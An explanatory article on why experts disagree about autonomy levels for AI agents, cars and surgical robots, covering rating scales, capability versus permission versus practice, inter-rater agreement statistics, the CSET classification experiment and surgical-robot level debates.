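# Why experts disagree about how autonomous an AI system is

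## What is an autonomy level, and what is being rated?

An autonomy level is a step on an ordered scale that ranks machines by how much they do without a human. The best-known scale is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a human could. Robotics researchers have made similar scales for surgical robots, and more recently others have made them for AI agents, programs in which an AI model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Well-informed people often disagree about which level a given system belongs at.

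The disagreement matters because regulators, lawyers and companies use levels to settle practical questions. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues want agents rated to estimate the risk they pose, choose the controls under which to release them, and divide liability between developers and users. They also quote the European Union's AI Act, which describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". On its own, that phrase would cover a thermostat. Levels may also be of limited help in deciding liability. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a trade-press account of a debate among specialists in how people work with machines, reports the criticism that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

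Companies treat autonomy as both a risk and a selling point. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) cite the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic, which associated "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. They also observe that companies, developers and the press promote autonomy as the next great shift in AI. A company may therefore want to advertise a system at a higher autonomy level than it reports in its safety documents.

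### The ten-level scale of 1978

Numbered autonomy levels go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. An operator might hand the computer a small underwater job, such as taking a nut off a bolt, and then take back the controls. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing such work between human and computer. Eight appear below, paraphrased from the version that later writers usually reprint.

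| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer lays out all the options |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
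| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to software for exploring data and found only five of the ten levels. At the highest of these five, the software acts on its own and then informs the user.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more automation must mean less human control. A modern camera sets its own focus and exposure but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture, so it has no good place on a one-dimensional scale. Shneiderman would rate automation and human control separately.

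The Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over how to define autonomy levels. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the board's finding that readers often take the scale to mean that someone hands a complete task to a computer and that a vehicle then operates at one level throughout. A real mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can divide the work between human and computer differently. But the board was judging levels as a plan for developing new machines, and a regulator who must decide which cars may drive without a human still needs some way to sort them.

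Levels are also ordinal, meaning they rank degrees of autonomy but don't measure the distance between them. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the step from level 1 to level 2 gives the human a list of options, while the step from level 5 to level 6 lets the computer act unless the human objects, instead of waiting for approval. There is no common unit for comparing these two changes, so the steps can't be assumed to be equal in size.

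This makes averages unreliable. Suppose system A has two functions, at levels 1 and 5, and system B has two, at levels 3 and 4. Their averages are 3 and 3.5, so B looks more autonomous. Squaring every level keeps the levels in the same order, but the averages become 13 and 12.5, so A looks more autonomous. Both numberings are equally valid on an ordinal scale, so a ranking by averages depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

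Bradshaw and colleagues object that it is not always clear which of two actions ranks higher on the scale. Cihon and colleagues give the example of one agent that asks for approval after every mouse click and another that tries several ways of retrieving information before asking. They leave open which is more autonomous, since the answer might depend on what kind of action the human is approving.

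### The unit of rating

A rater also has to choose the unit of rating, which may be a feature, a task, a whole product, a model, or one deployment of that model. Under SAE's standard, the unit is a feature. A car may have one feature for motorways and another for parking, each with its own level, so asking what level "the car" has reached changes the unit. Under the standard, a level also reflects the manufacturer's design intent. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of how American road-safety regulators use the levels, quotes the standard's description of them as "assigned, rather than measured".

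Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. On that view, a model has no single level of autonomy, because two companies can build it into different products and let it do very different amounts on its own.

### Capability, permission and practice

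The word "autonomous" has more than one meaning. Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a good deal unaided, but a mistake would have been so serious that a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

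In plainer terms, the two are capability, which is what a system could do alone, and permission, which is what people allow it to do alone. A third quantity, practice, is what it does alone in use. All three can differ in a single product, as they do in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software.

Claude Code is capable of working overnight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and receives finished code changes to review by morning. For a long time, though, Claude Code was permitted to do much less without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) explained that the default settings required a human to approve every file change and command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away.

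Many users seem to have approved these requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 97% of the requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and should be approved, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

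In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers were not protecting their own code, so working programmers may well be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful for the approval step to amount to real control.

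In August 2026 Anthropic made that automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions it classifies as risky and lets the rest proceed. This default let the agent do more without asking but didn't change the underlying model, so it should have changed a rating of permission without affecting a rating of capability.

Experts disagree about which of these quantities should be called autonomy. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which is close to permission. By this definition, a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a simple one that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, may have high autonomy. Anthropic's researchers measured practice by timing how long Claude Code worked before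 it finished, stopped to ask something, or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

That growth was smooth across model releases, whereas growth caused only by more capable models would have come in jumps. The researchers concluded that the models could already handle more autonomy than they exercised. Experienced users switched off individual approvals in over 40% of sessions, against roughly 20% for newcomers, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so looser approval does not always mean neglect.

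### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable if separate raters who apply the same scale to the same system arrive at the same level. It is valid if the level measures what the raters mean to measure. Reliability is easier to achieve than validity. If raters all copy the level a carmaker has declared, they will agree perfectly, but a buyer may still learn little from their rating about how much of the driving the car does on a wet night.

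Cihon and colleagues tested the reliability of their method. Three researchers read the source code of ten applications built on AutoGen, a free software framework for agents, and scored each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.67 for how the software organises the exchanges among its agents. It was only 0.30 for what actions the system can take, seemingly the simplest question of the five, partly because developers can add their own tools, which do not appear in the framework's code.

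Whether an autonomy score is valid depends on what it is meant to measure. A rater can learn from an agent's code what the developer built it to do and where it must stop and ask a human, but not whether the human reads the request. A score based on code inspection could therefore be a good measure of what the agent is allowed to do alone, but a poor measure of how autonomously it operates in practice.

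### One coding agent, three levels

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent with Claude Code's old default settings to move a company's records to a new database, then spends hours clicking "approve" without reading the requests. A lawyer, an auditor and a safety tester, who all have the same settings file, log and test results, each rate the agent on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The lawyer rates what the agent had authority to do. The settings let it act only after a human approved, which is level 5. The auditor rates what happened that evening. The log shows that a human approved every request within a second, so in effect the agent acted and the human found out afterwards, which is level 7. The tester rates what the agent could do without approval requests. In a trial without them, it worked until morning and reported to a human only when it chose to, which is level 9. None of them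 has a fact wrong. They can agree that the settings required approval and that nobody read the requests, and still give different ratings.

Raters who agree to rate permission alone may still disagree about task decomposition, the division of a job into parts that either a human or a machine may perform. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes guidance for medical equipment that splits a machine's work into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The coding agent's work can also be split. It reads files without asking, which looks like level 7, and changes them only with approval, which is level 5. A rater will answer 7 if they go by the part with the highest level, or 5 if they go by the riskiest part.

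Raters may also disagree because they assume different fallbacks, meaning what happens, and who acts, when the system fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. The 1978 scale has no entry for failure, so raters make their own assumptions. If the transfer breaks off halfway and leaves the database unusable, a rater who assumes a skilled programmer will repair it sees the system as an assistant, while one who assumes the user lacks that skill sees it as an agent responsible for the whole job, including repairs.

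The last candidate is supervision latency, the time from the moment something goes wrong to the moment a human's correction takes effect. Nagy and Haidegger argue that a surgical robot's reaction time becomes important once the robot, rather than the surgeon, has to notice an emergency and either deal with it or request a handover. For the coding agent, the problem appears at level 6. If the programmer has thirty seconds to veto each command, the agent is at level 6 only if the programmer can understand the command and stop it in that time. If the programmer needs two minutes, the agent is effectively at level 7.

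## How much do raters disagree when they rate the same system?

To measure how much raters disagree, a researcher has to have several people independently rate the same systems on the same scale, then compare their answers. Few researchers have done this for autonomy. In the largest experiment, members of the public agreed on an autonomy level for at most a quarter of the systems. Studies with specialist raters are small, and in most of them the specialists rated something other than finished AI products.

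### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of systems that two raters place at the same level. It is misleading when most systems belong at one level, because two raters who answer "Level 1" nearly every time will often agree even if they ignore the systems.

Suppose two raters sort 100 systems into Level 1 and anything higher, with these results:

| | Rater B: Level 1 | Rater B: higher | Total |
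|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: Level 1 | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Rater A: higher | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 8 = 88 systems, or 88%. To estimate how much of this is chance, imagine that each rater still puts 86% of systems at Level 1 but picks them blindly. Both would choose Level 1 for 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of systems, and both would choose a higher level for 0.14 × 0.14 = 2%. Chance alone would therefore produce about 76% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have covered:

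kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.50

The raters' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect. Their disagreement was concentrated among the systems that matter most to a regulator. The raters agreed on only 8 of the 20 systems that at least one of them put above Level 1.

Researchers commonly call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* follows this convention. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and kappa also depends on the mix of systems. If the same two raters each put half the systems in another sample at Level 1 and disagreed on 12, they would still agree on 88%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.76. Kappas from two studies with different samples are therefore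 hard to compare.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two annotators labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. For the label "Conflict of Interest Protections", they agreed on 97% of the records, yet kappa was 0.17. Nearly all their agreement was on records where neither applied the label. One annotator applied it to three records and the other to eight, with only one record in common.

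### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements equally, so Level 1 against Level 2 counts as much as Level 1 against Level 5. This ignores the order of the levels. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty. The usual version squares the distance, so the penalty is 1 for ratings one level apart, 4 for two levels apart, and 16 for four levels apart. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

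*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) had two raters, both authors of the paper, separately rate how much 20 participants had delegated to an AI, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level for half the participants and were one level apart on the rest. If a one-level gap counts as a penalty of 1, the average penalty was 0.5. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.65, which implies an average penalty of about 1.43 under chance, since 1 − 0.5/1.43 = 0.65. A reader could fairly describe this result as 50% agreement, as "substantial" agreement, or as 100% agreement to within one level.

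The choice of statistic can change how much raters appear to agree. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, evaluators scored chatbots' advice on managing blood-thinning drugs around surgery. For one chatbot's advice on the type of anaesthesia, the same scores gave a kappa of 0.393 ("fair") without weights and 0.627 ("substantial") with them. Weighting by the squared distance between ratings also treats the levels as evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify.

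Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and can be calculated when some ratings are missing. Researchers can also choose a distance measure that suits the scale, including one for ordered levels that doesn't assume equal steps between them.

### The CSET experiment

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ran the largest test of whether people can agree on autonomy levels. For *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) collected 1,831 classifications from 361 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States and had at least a high-school education, and 13% reported high familiarity with AI. Each classified three to five systems from short descriptions, and the survey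 took just under 11 minutes on average. The systems included the Aegis missile defence system, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, a credit scorer and a program that finds icebergs in satellite images.

CSET had developed four frameworks in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Each respondent used one of them.

| Framework | Autonomy levels | Other features to rate |
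|---|---|---|
| A | High, medium, low, none | Impact |
| B | Significant, some, minimal | Impact |
| C | Action, decision, perception | Impact |
| D | High, medium, low, none | Impact and seven more, such as industry and type of data |

Impact means the harm or disruption the system's decisions could cause. In Framework C, a system with action autonomy decides and acts without a human. A system with decision autonomy produces a prediction or recommendation and leaves the action to a human. A system with perception autonomy only flags information for a human to evaluate.

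Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level. Framework C did best of the three that covered only autonomy and impact. Respondents using it gave a consistent impact level to five of eight systems but a consistent autonomy level to only two. With Framework D, they gave a consistent autonomy level to one of seven systems. The systems people agreed on tended to be at the top of the scale. Aegis, which detects incoming missiles and fires at them, got a consistent autonomy level under Frameworks A, B and C. People seem able to recognise a machine that acts alone and to disagree mostly about lower levels.

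The result depends heavily on the 65% threshold. When Aiken lowered it to a bare majority, the number of systems with a consistent autonomy level more than doubled under Framework C, which means at least five of the eight had one. So most systems had a majority answer, but seldom a large one. Even 65% is a modest level of agreement. If 65% of people choose one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, two people picked at random will give the same answer only 48% of the time.

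Aiken also calculated this pairwise agreement directly, and it ranged from 94% for the impact of Aegis to 28% for the autonomy of two systems under Framework A: an aircraft system that looks for people and vessels in distress, and a tool that scores the quality of face images. Framework A has four autonomy levels, so raters choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

The wording of the levels may explain much of this disagreement. In the questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, a medium-autonomy system provides predictions or recommendations for a human to act on, while a low-autonomy system flags information for a human to act on. The rescue system marks on-screen shapes that may be people in the water. A rater could call each mark a prediction that somebody is there, or a flag for the crew to check. The crew decides what to do in either case, so the level depends on how the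 rater describes what the system does.

### When the public and the experts differed

Caster predicts harmful interactions between drugs for scientists to evaluate. Of the members of the public who rated it under Framework D, 76% chose medium autonomy, while the experts who supplied the reference answers chose low. The public's rating is arguably more defensible, because under Framework A's definitions of the same labels, a system that makes predictions for a human to judge has medium autonomy. Whichever rating is right, high agreement among raters doesn't establish that their rating is valid.

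CSET produced each reference answer by merging the classifications of several experts, usually three to five, including CSET researchers and members of an OECD working group. The experts sometimes disagreed, so Aiken treats accuracy, meaning a match with the reference answer, as a weaker measure of a framework than consistency. Aiken doesn't report how often they disagreed, which would be the most useful number in the study for judging disagreement among experts.

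Aiken also recruited 11 US government staff, who used Frameworks A, B and C. Their ratings were consistent for 29% of the autonomy questions and 57% of the impact questions. They matched the reference answers 58% of the time, compared with 52% for the online respondents. Only four to six of the staff rated each system, so a single rater can shift these percentages. With five raters, for example, four have to agree to pass the 65% threshold, so one person changing their answer can make a consistent rating inconsistent.

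Many online respondents read the same descriptions and drew different conclusions, which is good evidence about how clearly a scale is written but not about how much experts disagree. A specialist could look up what Caster does with its predictions, which should remove some of the disagreement, since Aiken found that answers varied more when a description gave no specific use for the system. But expertise can also add disagreement, because a lawyer and a safety engineer bring different ideas of what autonomy is, while a member of the public may have no fixed idea of it. People who reported more familiarity with AI were no more accurate than the rest, although only seven described themselves as extremely familiar.

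The 11 officials are more like the people who would use such a scale at work. They too seemed to find autonomy harder to rate than impact, but the group is too small to estimate how much harder. Officials also aren't necessarily experts on missile defence or drug chemistry.

### Do rubrics and clearer labels help?

In the first round of the experiment, half the respondents could consult a rubric while they rated, a grid summarising each combination of autonomy and impact. Those without it matched the reference answers 43% of the time on average, less often than those with it. The difference was statistically significant, though Aiken used a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach. Both groups used Framework A, so this comparison is a fair test of the rubric. The rubric did not eliminate disagreement, since respondents had it when pairwise agreement fell to 28%.

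Aiken also concludes that people rate autonomy better when the levels have descriptive names, such as "action" and "decision", than when they are called "high" and "medium". The evidence for this is weaker, and the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a summary of the same experiment, mentions only "some evidence". Besides having different labels from Framework C, Framework A had longer definitions, an extra level and no worked examples, and different people had used it three months earlier.

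Frameworks B and C make a better comparison because they define the autonomy levels identically and only the levels' names differ: "significant", "some" and "minimal" in one, "action", "decision" and "perception" in the other. Aiken found that the difference in how consistently respondents rated autonomy was mainly between Framework A and these two, and that individual respondents were about equally accurate with B and C. Framework C's overall lead came mostly from its impact ratings. Shorter definitions and worked examples may therefore explain much of the improvement that Aiken attributes to descriptive labels.

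### The AI Incident Database

CSET later had its own annotators rate autonomy for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The explanations in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give three levels:

| Level | How the system operated |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independently, with no human overseeing it at the time |
| 2 | Independently, while a human watched and could override it |
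| 3 | By making suggestions that a human chose whether to follow |

Level 1 is the most autonomous, whereas higher numbers mean more autonomy in the SAE driving levels and Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An annotator who confused the two directions would distort the agreement scores. Suppose two annotators judge every system identically, but one numbers the levels backwards. Their ratings will match only on Level 2. If the incidents are spread evenly over the three levels, their percent agreement will be 33%, their ordinary kappa 0 and their quadratic-weighted kappa −1, the lowest possible score.

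A more substantial problem is that the published definitions of Level 2 differ. In the charts, a human "actively observes" a Level 2 system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which sets out the fields for one annotator, requires only that a human "can observe and override" the system. Suppose a driver is asleep while a driver-assistance feature steers the car. The first definition suggests Level 1, because nobody is actively observing. The second suggests Level 2 if it only requires that the driver was in a position to watch and take over.

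According to CSET, its staff applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently before a colleague reviewed their work. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so the data needed to measure agreement appears to exist. But neither CSET nor the database seems to have published a kappa, or even a percent agreement, for the autonomy field.

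Such a figure would need careful reading, because the annotators worked from news stories. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes reports of car crashes that lack the technical details needed to tell one incident from another. Two annotators could share the same idea of autonomy and still guess differently about whether anyone was watching.

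### Studies with specialist raters

No one seems to have published a study in which independent experts rate the same AI products for autonomy and the researchers report how much the experts agreed. Cihon and colleagues come fairly close, but their raters scored separate attributes of each application rather than its overall level of autonomy.

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), specialists placed 30 widely used AI agents on Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user can only observe. Each specialist filled in certain kinds of information for all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, under 3%. This figure doesn't measure agreement about autonomy, because reviewing an existing answer is easier than producing one independently,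 and the entries include plain facts such as prices and release dates.

Staufer and colleagues also allow a product to have a range of levels. They rate Claude Code L1 to L4 because it behaves much like a simple chatbot in its planning mode and takes many steps on its own when the user turns on automatic approval. The range describes the product accurately, but one expert could rate it L1 and another L4, and both ratings would fall within the range. A fixed aggregation rule would give a single rating, as in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, which assigns each robot its highest level of capability.

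*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) recruited a larger group of 52 AI specialists, but they rated work tasks instead of AI systems. At least two specialists rated each task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.539 for how far current AI could automate the task and 0.511 for how much human involvement would be feasible. The researchers also ordered extra reviews to keep the ratings of each task close together, so the specialists' initial ratings may have agreed less.

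Specialists can agree much more closely than this. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers who sorted software developers' written answers by autonomy level agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.94. Agreement was even higher in *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), where researchers rated the autonomy of 49 medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They judged 23 to be assistive, meaning that a clinician still had to make or confirm the decision. Another 12 supplied information by themselves, and 14 supplied a decision.

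Two investigators rated every device separately. Their intraclass correlation, a statistic that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.97. They had the advantage of using a scale that their own team had designed. The ratings also depended largely on what each device was permitted to do, which the manufacturer had put in writing. Many of the FDA approval documents that the investigators used state explicitly that a clinician must verify the device's output or remains responsible for the diagnosis.

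The same two people, using the same documents, agreed less when they judged which stage of a clinician's work each device took over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying it out (correlation 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). To judge this, they first had to divide the clinician's job into those stages. A device that measures how well a heart pumps is analysing information, and one that reports a heart condition is selecting a decision, but many devices do some of both.

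## Does a surgical robot's level depend on how the operation is divided into tasks?

Some surgical robots cut bone to a plan that a surgeon has approved. Some researchers put such robots at Level 3 and others at Level 4, on scales that both run from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). They agree on what the surgeon and the robot each do, but disagree about whether the surgeon's approval of the plan or the robot's cutting should set the level.

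### Two six-level scales

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy as "one possible framework", because medical robots had no scale like the one for cars. In 2024, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* introduced a revision of that scale, the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR).

| Level | Yang and colleagues | LASR |
|---|---|---|
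| 0 | The robot follows the user's commands | There is no robot |
| 1 | The robot guides or assists while a human keeps continuous control | The surgeon controls every movement, with some help from the robot |
| 2 | The robot performs a specific task that a human starts | The robot performs a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects and sets up |
| 3 | The system generates strategies and a human selects or approves one | The robot proposes plans for the patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out |
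| 4 | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot chooses the best plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves |
| 5 | The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human | The robot plans and performs the whole procedure without approval |

Yang and colleagues described the step from Level 1 to Level 2 as a change from continuous to discrete control. At Level 2, a surgeon might show the robot where a line of stitches should go, then watch it sew. They compared a Level 4 robot to a trainee surgeon operating under a senior one, and regarded Level 5 as science fiction.

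Specialists can also differ when they use the same scale. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices had already reached Level 3. A few years later, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues adopted Yang's levels in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* and found commercial surgical robots "solidly resting at Level-0". Part of the gap arises because Yang's scale covers all medical robots, and one example of Level 3 is a powered artificial leg that adjusts to its wearer.

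The article by Attanasio and colleagues is also inconsistent. It describes commercial platforms as having no autonomy and pictures AquaBeam, a prostate robot, among them, but later presents AquaBeam as Level 2. The first description is probably a loose generalisation, but anyone who relied on it would give AquaBeam the wrong level.

### Generate, select, execute, monitor

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, splits a medical machine's work into four functions in its technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). For a bone-cutting robot, generating options means drafting a plan of which bone to remove, selecting one means settling on a plan, executing it means cutting, and monitoring the result means checking that the cut is going as intended.

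The idea of automating a job stage by stage is older. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, specialists in how people work with machines, divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each stage could have its own degree of automation, so a machine might gather information without help but leave every action to a person. Sheridan had co-written the ten-level scale of 1978, which rates the whole job with one number.

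The model from 2000 and the IEC report divide the work differently. The model has two stages for handling information and one for deciding, while the report has two functions for deciding and a separate one for monitoring. Software that measures a patient's thigh bone on a scan is clearly analysing information under the model, but a rater using the report has to judge whether measuring the bone is part of generating a plan or only preparation for it. So raters can disagree about how to divide the work before they rate any of it.

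The LASR levels depend on whether the surgeon or the robot performs each of the four IEC functions. At Levels 0 and 1 the surgeon performs all four, though at Level 1 the robot helps with executing and monitoring. At Level 2 the robot takes over those two functions, and at Level 3 it also generates the plan. At Levels 4 and 5 the robot performs all four, but at Level 4 the surgeon must approve the plan first.

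If either a human or a machine can perform each of the four functions, there are 16 ways to share the work. The six LASR levels cover only four of them. No level covers, for example, software that drafts a plan which the surgeon then selects, carries out and monitors alone. Attanasio and colleagues put such software, including programs that suggest where the instruments should enter the body, at Level 1. But a rater who treats plan-making as the mark of Level 3 might put it higher.

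An appendix to the IEC report gives three example methods for classifying a machine's degree of autonomy: descriptive, binary and weighted. The weighted method treats each of the four functions separately. Because these are examples rather than requirements, two manufacturers could agree about who performs each function and still summarise the result differently.

Another framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), measures autonomy separately from difficulty. It came from a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. As Nagy and Haidegger describe it, a rater gives a machine separate scores from 1 to 10 for its independence from humans, the complexity of its surroundings and the complexity of its mission.

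Nagy and Haidegger adapted this approach to surgery. They score surroundings from 1 to 5. Bone outside the body scores 3 because it is rigid, and a living body with all its natural movements scores 5. They score tasks the same way, with stitching at 4 and stopping a sudden bleed at 5. These scores show that two robots at the same autonomy level can have jobs of very different difficulty. However, the autonomy score is still one number for the whole job, so a rater needs a rule for combining the parts.

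### Robots that copy the surgeon's hands

With the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical, the surgeon sits at a console and instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 0. They include robots that scale down the surgeon's movements, because the result is still the motion the surgeon wanted. On the LASR scale, teleoperation and tremor filtering are examples of Level 1.

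This difference arises because the scales start in different places. Task decomposition can't explain it, since everyone agrees that the surgeon performs the whole operation. LASR's Level 0 means operating without a robot, so every surgical robot is at least Level 1 by definition. The LASR researchers took their definition of a surgical robot from international standards, under which it has "a degree of autonomy", and this may be why they put no robots at Level 0.

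The FDA applied a similar definition and reached the opposite conclusion about the same machines. FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a discussion paper that does not set policy, says that a robot must have a degree of autonomy. Since no product on the market performed minimally invasive surgery autonomously, the agency preferred the term "robotically-assisted" devices. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* states that such a device is "not actually a robot" because it needs direct human control.

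According to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, the FDA chose this term to emphasise that none of the systems it had cleared had any autonomy. That claim is broader than the FDA's, which was about devices that work through small incisions. For robots used in hip replacement, the FDA's *Product Classification* describes robotically controlled tools that carry out surgical movements "under user supervision", which is a much looser form of control than moving the tools directly.

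The difference between Level 0 and Level 1 can matter in court. Attanasio and colleagues write that because the da Vinci makes no decisions, Intuitive could claim that the surgeon was wholly responsible unless the machine had a technical failure. By 2016, only two of more than 3,000 lawsuits against the company had reached trial, which they attribute to this approach. But lawsuits can end early for many reasons, including settlements, so the figure doesn't show that courts accepted the argument.

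The Senhance, another console-operated robot, has a wider spread of ratings. In clearing it, the FDA repeated that such a device is not a robot. LASR puts it at Level 2. Its listed features include automated camera control and software that identifies anatomy and safety hazards. The surgeon still moves the instruments, so the higher level probably rests on these supporting functions. The FDA and LASR may also be describing different versions of the Senhance, because LASR grouped older generations of a robot with the newest one.

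### Robots that cut to a plan

The TSolution One prepares bone for knee and hip implants. Its software designs a plan from the patient's anatomy, and the robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. LASR puts it at Level 3, because the system generates the plan but the surgeon has the final say over it.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone milling of this kind at Level 4 because, once the surgeon has approved the plan and matched it to the patient's anatomy, the machine rather than the surgeon's hand removes the bone. They also put laser eye surgery at Level 4, where the surgeon sets the parameters and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea. They place pacemakers at Level 5 "in all but name", since they act on the heart for years with no clinician involved.

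On the LASR scale, a bone-milling robot's level depends on who makes the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues base it on who cuts. They also rate a single step, calling milling a "level-4 action on tissue", whereas a LASR level applies to the whole robot.

A Level 4 rating is difficult to defend for this robot. A Level 4 robot makes medical decisions on Yang's scale and chooses the plan on LASR's. This robot does neither, because it follows a plan chosen by the surgeon. The cutting doesn't justify Level 4 either, since a machine can also cut tissue at Levels 2 and 3. Gumbs and colleagues have a stronger case for paying attention to the cutting, because a malfunction there could directly injure the patient, whoever wrote the plan.

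Robots that drill into the jaw for dental implants get a lower level. In *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied Yang's scale and put robots that drill to a plan by themselves at Level 2. The lower level reflects a difference in the work. Clinicians use planning software to position a virtual implant on a scan of the patient's jaw, so the plan is largely theirs. A LASR rater would probably choose Level 2 as well. Only Gumbs and colleagues' approach would put the dental robots at Level 4.

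AquaBeam supports this reading. The surgeon outlines the prostate on an ultrasound image, and a water jet then removes the tissue automatically. LASR and Attanasio et al. both put it at Level 2 because the surgeon supplies the plan.

It isn't always clear who makes the plan, because planning can also have several parts. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, a research system, sews tissue together. In its automatic mode, the surgeon draws the line to sew and the robot works out where to place each stitch. Attanasio and colleagues put it at Level 2 because the surgeon defines the line. But their own example of Level 3 is a robot that works out the stitching points from live images and then sews. A rater who thinks placing the stitches is the important part of the plan could give the research robot Level 3.

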